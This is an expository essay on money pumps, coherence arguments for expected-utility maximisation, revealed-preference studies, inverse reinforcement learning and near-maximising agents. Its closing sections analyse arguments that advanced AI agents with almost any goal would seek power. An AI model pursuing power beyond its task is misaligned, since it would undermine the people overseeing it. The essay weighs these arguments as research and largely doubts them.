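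A money pump is a series of trades that a person willingly accepts one by one but that leaves them with less than they started with. The traveller who paid £90 to get back to Paris made such a series of trades. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a cheaper money pump in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose a man prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and a waiter is about to serve him mushroom.

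1. The man pays a penny to have pineapple instead.
2. The waiter offers him onion in place of the pineapple, free of charge, and he accepts.
3. The waiter offers him mushroom in place of the onion, also free, and he accepts.

He has the slice he started with and a penny less. The argument assumes only that he would rather have the penny than not, so it doesn't depend on any topping being better than another. His plan is dominated, meaning that another plan is better in some way he cares about and worse in none.

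If he knew that all three offers were coming, he could avoid the loss by stopping at pineapple, because he would see that accepting the onion leads back to mushroom. But a cleverer waiter can make him lose money even if he looks ahead. This waiter announces that the man can have onion for a penny. If he declines, he can have pineapple free, and if he declines that too, he can choose between mushroom and onion, also free. The man knows he would choose mushroom at the end, and he prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he would take the pineapple if he declined the first offer. Since he prefers onion to pineapple, he accepts the first offer and pays a penny for a slice he could have had free.

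Yudkowsky also gives a money pump for Allais's pattern. A woman prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A switch selects one prize from the first pair, and it starts at the certain million. Someone will soon toss a coin. On heads she gets nothing, and on tails she gets whatever the switch selects. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to move it back. She ends up a penny worse off on heads, and two pennies worse off on tails, than if she had left the switch alone.

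Obeying independence would protect her from this loss, but she can also avoid it without changing her preference in either pair of gambles. If she foresees that she will move the switch back, she can decline to pay the first penny. If she is good at sticking to plans, she can move the switch once and leave it there. Paying someone to hold her to her plan would still waste money, since she could have followed it for free.

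### Does avoiding losses require expected utility?

Someone who maximises expected utility is safe from money pumps, because she never accepts a trade that lowers her expected utility, and ending up with the same goods and less money would lower it. The blog post *Money pumping* adds that people are vulnerable only to the extent that they deviate from the axioms. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that any agent who avoids dominated plans must behave as if it maximised expected utility. He has advanced AI in mind, but the argument would apply equally to people.

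His best example works without a swindler. Robert runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save two more lives and have $900,000 left over by doing the reverse. Apart from complications when an option is too large for his budget, Robert can save as many lives as possible only if his choices fit a single price per life, even if he never thinks of one.

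Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his examples are not proofs, and he refers readers to established theorems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of those theorems supports the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's show that preferences obeying certain axioms fit expected utility, but they are not about losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict only a person's beliefs. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky calls the real argument, shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

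In the discussion that followed, Thornley said he would not object to the milder claim that some theorems are relevant to whether agents are coherent. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* raises a problem in the other direction. Savage's axioms give every single state a probability of zero, like the chance that a dart lands on one exact point. If one act pays £100 more than another in just one state and the same in all others, the two therefore have equal expected utility, and a maximiser might choose the worse one. This hardly matters in practice, but it shows that avoiding dominated acts and maximising expected utility are different requirements.

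### The egg and the album

Thornley's main case is a person who can't rank some options. Suppose a woman can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, and still can't when $100 is added to the egg. She isn't indifferent between them, because then any improvement to the egg would make her prefer it. Her preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them.

She seems easy to exploit. She starts with the egg and $100, and a dealer offers her the album in exchange for both. She has no preference either way, so she may accept. The dealer then offers her the egg alone for the album, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she has the egg again but has lost $100.

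Thornley proposes a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. The woman gave up the egg and $100, which is better than the egg alone, so she keeps the album. Following the rule doesn't go against her preferences, since she had none between the album and the egg. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if everything still on offer were worse than something she had turned down, and a person who looks ahead would not have got into that position. Thornley assumes that she knows which trades are coming and that her preferences, where she has them, are transitive.

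The rule makes her choices depend on her history. If she had started with the album, she could have swapped it for the egg without breaking the rule. Over a long series of trades, she will behave more and more like someone with a complete ranking, because each option she turns down excludes others later. But the ranking she seems to have will depend on which offers came first.

Many large decisions people make look like hers. Someone who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music can pick either without losing anything. But she ends up worse off if she gives up a good post in medicine for music and then gives up music for a worse post in medicine.

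### A theorem about where you end up

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) proved a small theorem that involves no trades or swindlers. Suppose a woman can walk from any room in her house to any other within a minute, and she cares only about which room she is in at noon. Suppose also that she always stays in the room she starts in. Staying in the kitchen is best only if no other room is better, and the same goes for every other room. So her behaviour can be the best possible only if she values all the rooms equally.

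In the general version, if a policy's choices contradict each other across all the possible final states, the policy is optimal only for someone who doesn't care about the result. Wentworth and Lorell add that the theorem easily extends to people who are nearly optimal. For example, if staying put never loses the woman more than 2 points, no room can be more than 2 points better than another.

Because the theorem fixes the outcomes in advance, it avoids the problem that any behaviour can be described as maximising something. But as Wentworth and Lorell point out, it leaves out uncertainty, so it can't support independence or anything else specific to expected utility. Applying it also requires comparing what a person would do from different starting points. Most people choose a career or a spouse from only one starting point, so the theorem is hard to apply to those choices.

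### A push of unknown strength

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the full argument that capable agents will maximise expected utility. One of his objections concerns continuity. A woman who violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. Each payment slightly reduces her risk, so she suffers no sure loss, though her spending may seem excessive.

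Bales also doubts that immunity to money pumps is much of an advantage. Companies compete ruthlessly, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every director is consistent. If one director ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards have kept majority voting, presumably because nobody exploits these cycles or because voting has other advantages. And someone who wants to exploit another person rarely needs a money pump, because lies and threats work on consistent people too.

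An inconsistent person can also see removing the inconsistency as a loss. If the man with the pizza stops preferring mushroom to onion, he may later pay to swap mushroom for onion, which is a worse slice by his present preferences. Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation probably pushes agents towards approximating expected utility, mostly in situations that they often face or where exploitation is a serious danger.

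Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also thinks there is a push, and explains why it can act on someone whose behaviour could be described as consistent. Adapting her example, suppose a man buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes $1 off for agreeing to go only in the evenings. He is now paying $6 for less than he could have had for $5. If he wants exercise and money, he has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that he wanted exactly this series of purchases.

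Grace expects such changes to leave people's goals much as they were. Someone who values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin. She doesn't know how strong the push is, but she notes that humans still give the usual answers to Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

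### What supermarket shoppers could lose

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) calculates how much money a trader could extract from real shoppers. The same calculation applies to the ticket buyer who contradicted herself when the prices were swapped. Each time, she spent 12 points on one bundle when the bundle she bought the other time would have cost 9.

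A trader with her first bundle in stock could sell it to her for 12 points and buy the second bundle for 9. After the swap, he could sell her the second for 12 and replace the first for 9. He would then have his original stock and 6 of her points, which is 25% of the 24 she spent. This percentage is the money-pump index.

The data covered 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. Echenique and colleagues grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for contradictions among up to four periods at a time. Of the 494 households, 396 had at least one contradiction. The typical index was about 6% of the household's spending on the purchases involved, or $12.80 for an average month's food spending of $213. Larger households and those with younger, richer or better-educated shoppers had lower indices.

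Even 6% may be too high. The researchers used shelf prices, but some shoppers had coupons, and price errors of that size could account for all the contradictions. The researchers rejected consistency for about 5% of the contradictions only when they assumed that the errors were five times smaller.

Simulated shoppers who spent at random contradicted themselves less often than the real ones. Only three or four of the 494 simulated households did so, probably because they spread their money over many products each month, which looks like a steady taste for variety. The study therefore shows that contradictions cost the real shoppers little, but not that these shoppers were more consistent than chance. It tests only for a stable ranking of groceries, so a shopper with an index of zero could still violate the independence axiom.

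A money pump doesn't always mean that the shopper made a mistake. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes a shopper who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. A trader could lose $2 on the first exchange and gain $4 on the second, for a profit of $2. But the shopper may just want more during a festival, when prices are high. The paper therefore also considers a trader who isn't allowed to lose money on any exchange. The most this trader can extract is zero if the purchases satisfy GARP. Otherwise, it equals the shopper's payoff loss in money, under the utility function that makes that loss smallest.

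### Why nobody collects the money

Echenique and colleagues treat their trader as fictional. A real trader would have to learn each family's habits, store food for months and persuade the family to buy from him. He would make only a few dollars each time, and the families might notice that they were losing money.

Competition also limits exploitation. If one waiter charges a penny for each swap of pizza, another can charge half a penny, and the fee falls until it barely covers the work. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive market, people with a wide range of unusual preferences never make a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, though a monopolist could exploit them. So the absence of money pumps from a market is no evidence that the people in it are consistent, and the market does little to correct those who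 aren't. According to an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004), when trading has its own costs, such losses are plausible only for people who wrongly predict their own behaviour.

Markets don't protect everyone from exploitation. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) considers people who decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by asking one previous buyer how it went. Suppose a £5 ticket has a 40% chance of paying £10. It is worth only £4 on average, but four people in ten will happen to ask a winner and buy a ticket. The paper shows that a market can exploit such people through speculation in a worthless asset.

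### Do markets ruin people with wrong beliefs?

Losses could also matter by shifting wealth from people who choose badly to people who choose well. Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal wealth and repeatedly bet against each other on a fair coin. Ann knows it is fair, while Ben thinks it has a 60% chance of landing heads. Each divides all their wealth between heads tickets and tails tickets in proportion to the probabilities they believe, which is the best policy for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

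Each head multiplies the ratio of Ben's wealth to Ann's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A head and a tail together therefore multiply it by 0.96. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, Ben has 13% as much as Ann, and after 200 tosses with 100 heads, he has less than 2%.

The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that accurate forecasters eventually take over in markets like this one if everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, long-run survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. All else equal, people who learn by Bayes' rule have an advantage, provided they didn't rule out the truth at the start. Among them, those who started with fewer possibilities do better because they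 have less to learn.

Patience can more than make up for inaccurate beliefs. If Ann saves 95% of her wealth between tosses and Ben saves 98%, Ben's wealth grows by about 2% relative to Ann's every two tosses. He eventually owns nearly everything, although he is still wrong about the coin.

Blume and Easley also show that these results can fail when markets are incomplete, as real markets are. If Ann and Ben could buy only shares in the same company, they couldn't bet on their disagreement. Ben might be too optimistic about the company, so he saves more and ends up richer than Ann. Most people also earn wages that they can't bet in advance, so someone who bets badly still gets new money every payday.

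Even where it works, this process selects for accurate beliefs, which the axioms don't require. Ben maximises expected utility throughout.

### Where a person with steady goals feels the push

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions that must hold for the risk of loss to make an agent more consistent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, must stand to lose enough to care, must want to fix it, and must be able to change its own preferences.

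The woman who wants to pay off her mortgage easily meets all four if she keeps £10,000 beyond her emergency savings in an account that earns 2% while she pays 5% on the loan. She loses £300 a year, her statements show both rates, and she can move the money in an afternoon. She can already tell from her goal which way to correct the mistake. The push is similarly strong for someone who keeps reversing the same choice at work, or who makes the same kind of forecast every week and sees the results.

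Losses push people much less strongly towards independence, because violations of it are harder to see. The same woman might pay extra for a guaranteed interest rate this year and, ten years later, gamble her pension on a small chance of a large gain. Even if the two decisions conflict in the way Allais's choices do, each looks sensible alone, and no account statement will ever show a loss from the conflict. Similarly, in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, practice reduced reversals more than violations of independence.

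## Which conclusions still hold for agents who only nearly maximise?

A near-maximiser is an agent whose payoff loss stays below some small bound. Conclusions about how well an agent does usually still hold for near-maximisers, but those about exactly what it does often fail, because very different choices can have almost the same payoff.

### Why small losses allow large errors

Suppose a farmer who uses 10% too much or too little fertiliser loses 1% of her profit, and the loss grows with the square of the error. If we know only that her profit is within 1% of the maximum, she could be using anything from 90% to 110% of the best amount. Of two such farmers with identical land and goals, one could use over a fifth more fertiliser than the other.

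Most smoothly varying payoffs are nearly flat around the best choice. If profit, for example, were still rising or falling there, a small change would increase it. The bound Chambers and Echenique proved likewise limits how much a person loses, but not how differently she chooses.

Other payoffs change abruptly. A man who reaches the station a minute late loses the whole journey. If one of a backgammon player's two possible moves is 5 points worse than the other, a near-maximiser who never gives up more than 1 point has to choose the better move, as an exact maximiser would.

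### Small losses that move a market

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed that errors which hardly matter to the people making them can noticeably affect a whole market. Suppose that in one town a 1% rise in a shop's price loses it about 2% of its sales, so the most profitable price is twice what an item costs the shop. Spending in the town and the shops' costs then both fall by 5%.

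Suppose spending and costs in a town fall by 5%. People buy as much as before if every shop cuts its prices by 5%, but 5% less if no shop does. Yet a shop that keeps its old price earns only 0.25% less than it could have by cutting it, because it sells 9.75% fewer items but makes 10.5% more on each. The percentage fall in the town's purchases is therefore 20 times the percentage loss in a shop's profit. If spending and costs had fallen by only 1%, the ratio would have been 100.

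The customers also lose more than the shops do. Each unsold item would have been worth about twice what it cost to supply.

The errors have to be in the same direction, since prices that are too high in some shops and too low in others would largely cancel out. But not every shop has to make them. If only half the shops cut their prices, purchases still fall by about 2.5%.

### How much do people respond to taxes?

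In 2012 the economist Raj Chetty applied the same reasoning to working hours. The elasticity of hours is roughly the percentage by which people would change their hours if their take-home pay per hour changed by 1%. Economists usually estimate it by comparing hours before and after a tax change, which assumes that people chose the best hours both times.

Suppose instead that people tolerate losing up to a fraction *δ* of their earnings. If someone's true elasticity is *E*, working a fraction *x* more or less than her ideal hours loses her about *x*²/(2*E*) of her earnings. She may therefore stray from the ideal by up to √(2*Eδ*). She might work too much before a tax cut and too little after it, or the reverse, so the measured change can be wrong by twice this amount. If her pay per hour changes by a fraction *d*, and *M* is the measured elasticity, then

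|*M* − *E*| ≤ 2√(2*Eδ*) / *d*.

Solving for *E* gives the lowest and highest possible values:

*E* = *M* + (4*δ*/*d*²) × (1 ± √(1 + *Md*²/(2*δ*))).

If pay changes by 20%, the measured elasticity is 0.25 and a worker tolerates a loss of 1%, the true elasticity could be anything from 0.03 to 2.5. At the bottom of that range, taxes hardly affect how much she wants to work, and at the top they affect it enormously. With a 50% change in pay and the same measured elasticity, the range shrinks to between 0.09 and 0.73, because a worker loses more by keeping the wrong hours when the change in pay is large.

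Chetty found that in studies of working hours, people who ignored the tax changes would typically have lost less than 1% of their earnings. By combining many studies, he still estimated a labour supply elasticity of 0.33. Economists can therefore learn from near-maximising behaviour, but they need large changes in incentives or a lot of evidence.

### Inferring what someone wants

Tax researchers try to measure one feature of people's preferences, whereas researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to infer a whole goal from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is impossible without assumptions about people's errors, so the observer needs a model of how people turn goals into choices, and no such model will be exactly right.

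An observer can misjudge how often an agent makes mistakes and still infer her preferences correctly, up to scale. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee three times out of four, and the observer assumes that she usually picks what she likes better. A common version of this assumption, Boltzmann rationality, sets the odds of choosing tea at exp(*b* × the difference in utility), where a higher *b* means fewer mistakes. Odds of 3 to 1 imply that *b* times the difference is about 1.1, so he infers a difference of about 1.1 if he thinks *b* is 1, and 0.55 if he thinks it is 2. All the other differences halve too, so her ranking and the relative distances between her utilities stay the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact.

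Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can misjudge the noise in a person's choices and still identify the best course of action, provided the person takes every option sometimes and the best options most often. An observer who assumes exact maximisation has no such guarantee. An exact maximiser's choices also reveal less, because if the woman always chose tea, we couldn't tell whether she liked it slightly more or much more.

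Mistakes about how people value the future are more dangerous. Suppose the woman values each day at 98% of the day before, but the observer thinks the figure is 99%. He could then suppose that she values each party at 990 units and the next day's hangover at −1,000. At 99%, the two cancel, so these values would never affect her behaviour and nothing she does could rule them out. But at her real 98%, a party and its hangover would together be worth 10 units. An adviser who knew how she valued the future, but trusted the observer about what she wanted, might advise her to keep going to parties for the rest of her life.

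The smaller the observer's mistake, the larger the imaginary pleasures have to be, but nothing in her behaviour limits their size. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) scores the difference between two goals from 0, when both rank every course of action in the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. It proves that, under the usual models of behaviour, an observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount rate can't guarantee a score below 0.5 between the inferred goal and the real one. The same applies to errors about how the person's actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate had presumed in their earlier paper that small errors of these kinds would have small effects.

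Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove a bad worst case, in which a person behaves almost exactly as the observer expects except for odd habits at precisely the points he happens to see. But they think such cases are unlikely in practice. They prove that

average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*,

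where *D* measures how far the observer's model diverges from the person's real behaviour, and *c* measures how sharply the evidence distinguishes between goals. If *c* is 2 and *D* is 0.01, the squared error averages at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about 0.1. To make this limit on the error ten times smaller, the observer would need a model with a hundredth of the divergence.

The result assumes that as someone steadily comes to value chocolate more, she never becomes first less and then more likely to choose any particular option. Hong and colleagues admit that even some simple navigation problems break this rule. They also assume that a single goal fits the evidence best, which excludes the imaginary parties and hangovers. Much of the disagreement comes from this second assumption, which Skalse and Abate say is usually false. They add that two goals can be numerically close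 but opposite, such as a tiny preference for tea and a tiny preference for coffee. But they concede that an observer could avoid some of their negative results by considering a narrower range of goals that still includes the real one.

Hong and colleagues also tested their claim with ten people in a game where they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play would misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the observer's model more like the real players, the inferred landing place became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred goal.

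The type of error people make matters more than the number. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality distorted inferences about what people want much more than the irrationality itself did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes she can see both will conclude that the larger reward isn't worth much more to her.

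### What a near-maximiser must know about the world

Near-maximisers' choices between bets can reveal a lot about probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and a woman can have either £1 if it rains or a ticket with a known chance of winning £1. If she never gives up more than 2p in expected winnings, she has to bet on rain when the ticket's chance is below 58% and take the ticket when it is above 62%. Her choices therefore reveal the chance of rain to within 2 percentage points. Halving the loss she tolerates would halve this error, whereas a small loss can allow a large mistake when payoffs are nearly flat around the best choice.

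Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use many switching points of this kind. They prove that an agent who chooses nearly as well as possible after a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The proof needs several conditions:

- The agent must do well after every change in a large family, including random mixtures of changes.
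- Its decision must not affect the surroundings that determine its payoff.
- The best decision must depend on those surroundings.
- The researcher must know the agent's utility function.

When the permitted loss is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to that loss. An agent that is allowed some loss may miss weak causal links. The theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

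Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents who pursue many-step goals. Suppose a car starts on 70% of cold mornings, and its owner bets on whether it will start on more than *k* of the next 100. If she bets well, she will switch from "more" to "not more" when *k* is around 70, which reveals roughly how reliable the car is. In the theorem, the agent has to bring about the same situation repeatedly, and its first action shows which result it is aiming for.

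Richens and colleagues assume a world with finitely many states, fixed rules, and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees everything and never randomises. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability *p* of any one-step result to within

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

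*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this to agents who randomise, but only if *δ* is below one half. Otherwise the agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin every time, which would give it at least half the best chance of success and reveal nothing. The table gives the largest possible error for a true probability of 50% and goals of up to 101 steps.

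| Permitted shortfall (*δ*) | Agent never randomises | Agent may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 points | 11 points |
| 20% | 8 points | 13 points |
| 40% | 9 points | 18 points |
| 49% | 10 points | 27 points |
| 90% | 22 points | No guarantee |

Longer goals make up for a larger permitted shortfall. With goals of 10,001 steps, even the agent in the bottom row must know the probability to within about 2 percentage points if it never randomises. But agents who aim only at immediate results need not learn any model, and even good planners can miss rare events. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance, goals of 101 steps guarantee that the agent knows that chance only to within 0.4 percentage points at best, so it need not know whether the event can happen at all.

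The theorems here don't assume any axioms of rational preference. Savage's theorem lets us attribute beliefs to anyone who obeys his axioms, but those beliefs can be false. In the theorems here, the agent's success guarantees that its choices reflect the real world, but not that it consults an internal model.

The guarantee doesn't automatically cover people with steady aims, because it requires competence at many different goals. A commuter who wants only to get to work could succeed every day and know nothing about the rest of the city. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent falls short on some goals, a false model of the world may fit its behaviour as well as the true one, and that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical points. But in a simulated world of 20 states, Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents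 that failed completely at some goals, when the agents' average loss was low.

### Do near-maximisers seek power?

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI argue that agents with almost any goal will seek power, because power helps them achieve their goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much of this claim follows from expected-utility theory. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility exactly, though he doubts the argument that the risk of sure losses will make them do so. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over final outcomes it can bring about, and he draws its utilities at random from a distribution that favours no outcome.

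One of his results concerns a stronger position that offers everything a weaker one does and extends the range in every direction. An agent who isn't indifferent between all the outcomes will certainly choose it. Suppose the traveller can name Cardiff, Bangkok or Amsterdam, and has a 50% chance of going to the city she names. Otherwise she goes to one of the other two at random. A stronger position raises the 50% to 51%. If her utilities for the three cities are 1, 0.75 and 0, this adds about 0.006 to her expected utility. An exact maximiser would take the stronger position, but a near-maximiser who tolerates losses of up to 0.01 might not.

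If the stronger position raised her chance to 90%, it would add 0.25, and ignoring it would be a serious mistake. In this example, the gain is at least half the increase in her chance, whatever the middle city is worth to her. So someone who tolerates losses of up to 0.01 has to accept any increase of more than 2 percentage points, if it is free and she will use it well.

This conclusion doesn't need the independence axiom. Tarsney's proof takes the best lottery in the weaker position and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Anyone who has a stable ranking, respects stochastic dominance and can rely on herself to carry out her plan would prefer the result. But his claim that free information is a form of power is less secure, because someone who weights risk as Buchak describes may turn such information down.

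Tarsney also assumes that agents will keep maximising after they gain power. If a man gains 0.05 from a stronger position but loses 0.01 at each of six extra decisions it requires, he ends up 0.01 worse off. A position that only adds options can't harm an exact maximiser with unlimited time to think, but it can harm someone who chooses badly when there are many options. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, points out that more options also take more deliberation.

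Gallow's main objection, that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, applies to exact maximisers too. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. He finds that ideally rational agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave more options open later, but he finds no general tendency to seek resources or survival.

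Tarsney accepts that we often can't clearly predict an agent's choices from the power each option offers. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 gets 1/3 and 1/2. The first agent does better in the first position and the second agent in the second, each by 1/6, so even rough maximisers with these goals would choose differently.

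Tarsney thinks the prediction is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Their gain from power could be large enough for a rough maximiser to notice. The prediction is weakest where power is risky to pursue and nobody can get much of it.

### Robust and fragile conclusions

We can decide whether a conclusion about maximisers carries over by comparing the loss the agent tolerates with what it would lose by acting differently.

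| Conclusion | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rejects much worse options | Yes | Choosing one would exceed its tolerated loss |
| It chooses the exact best amount of something | No | Payoffs are nearly flat around the best amount |
| A market responds as if everyone maximised | Not if errors point the same way | Each person's loss is small, but the effects add up |
| Its noisy choices reveal what it likes best | Yes, if it picks the best option most often | Misjudging the amount of noise only changes the scale |
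| Its choices reveal its whole goal | Not without limits on the possible goals | Very different goals can fit if the observer misjudges how it values the future |
| It has an approximate model of its world | Yes, if it is competent at enough long-term goals | A badly wrong model would make it fail at some of them |
| It takes any free increase in power | No | The gain may be too small to matter to it |
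| It takes a large, free increase in power | Yes, if it can use the power well | Refusing would exceed its tolerated loss |

The tolerated loss has to be measured over the whole period that the conclusion covers. An investor who loses 1% of her wealth each year through a poor choice comes close to maximising in any one year, but after 50 years she has only about 61% of what she could have had.
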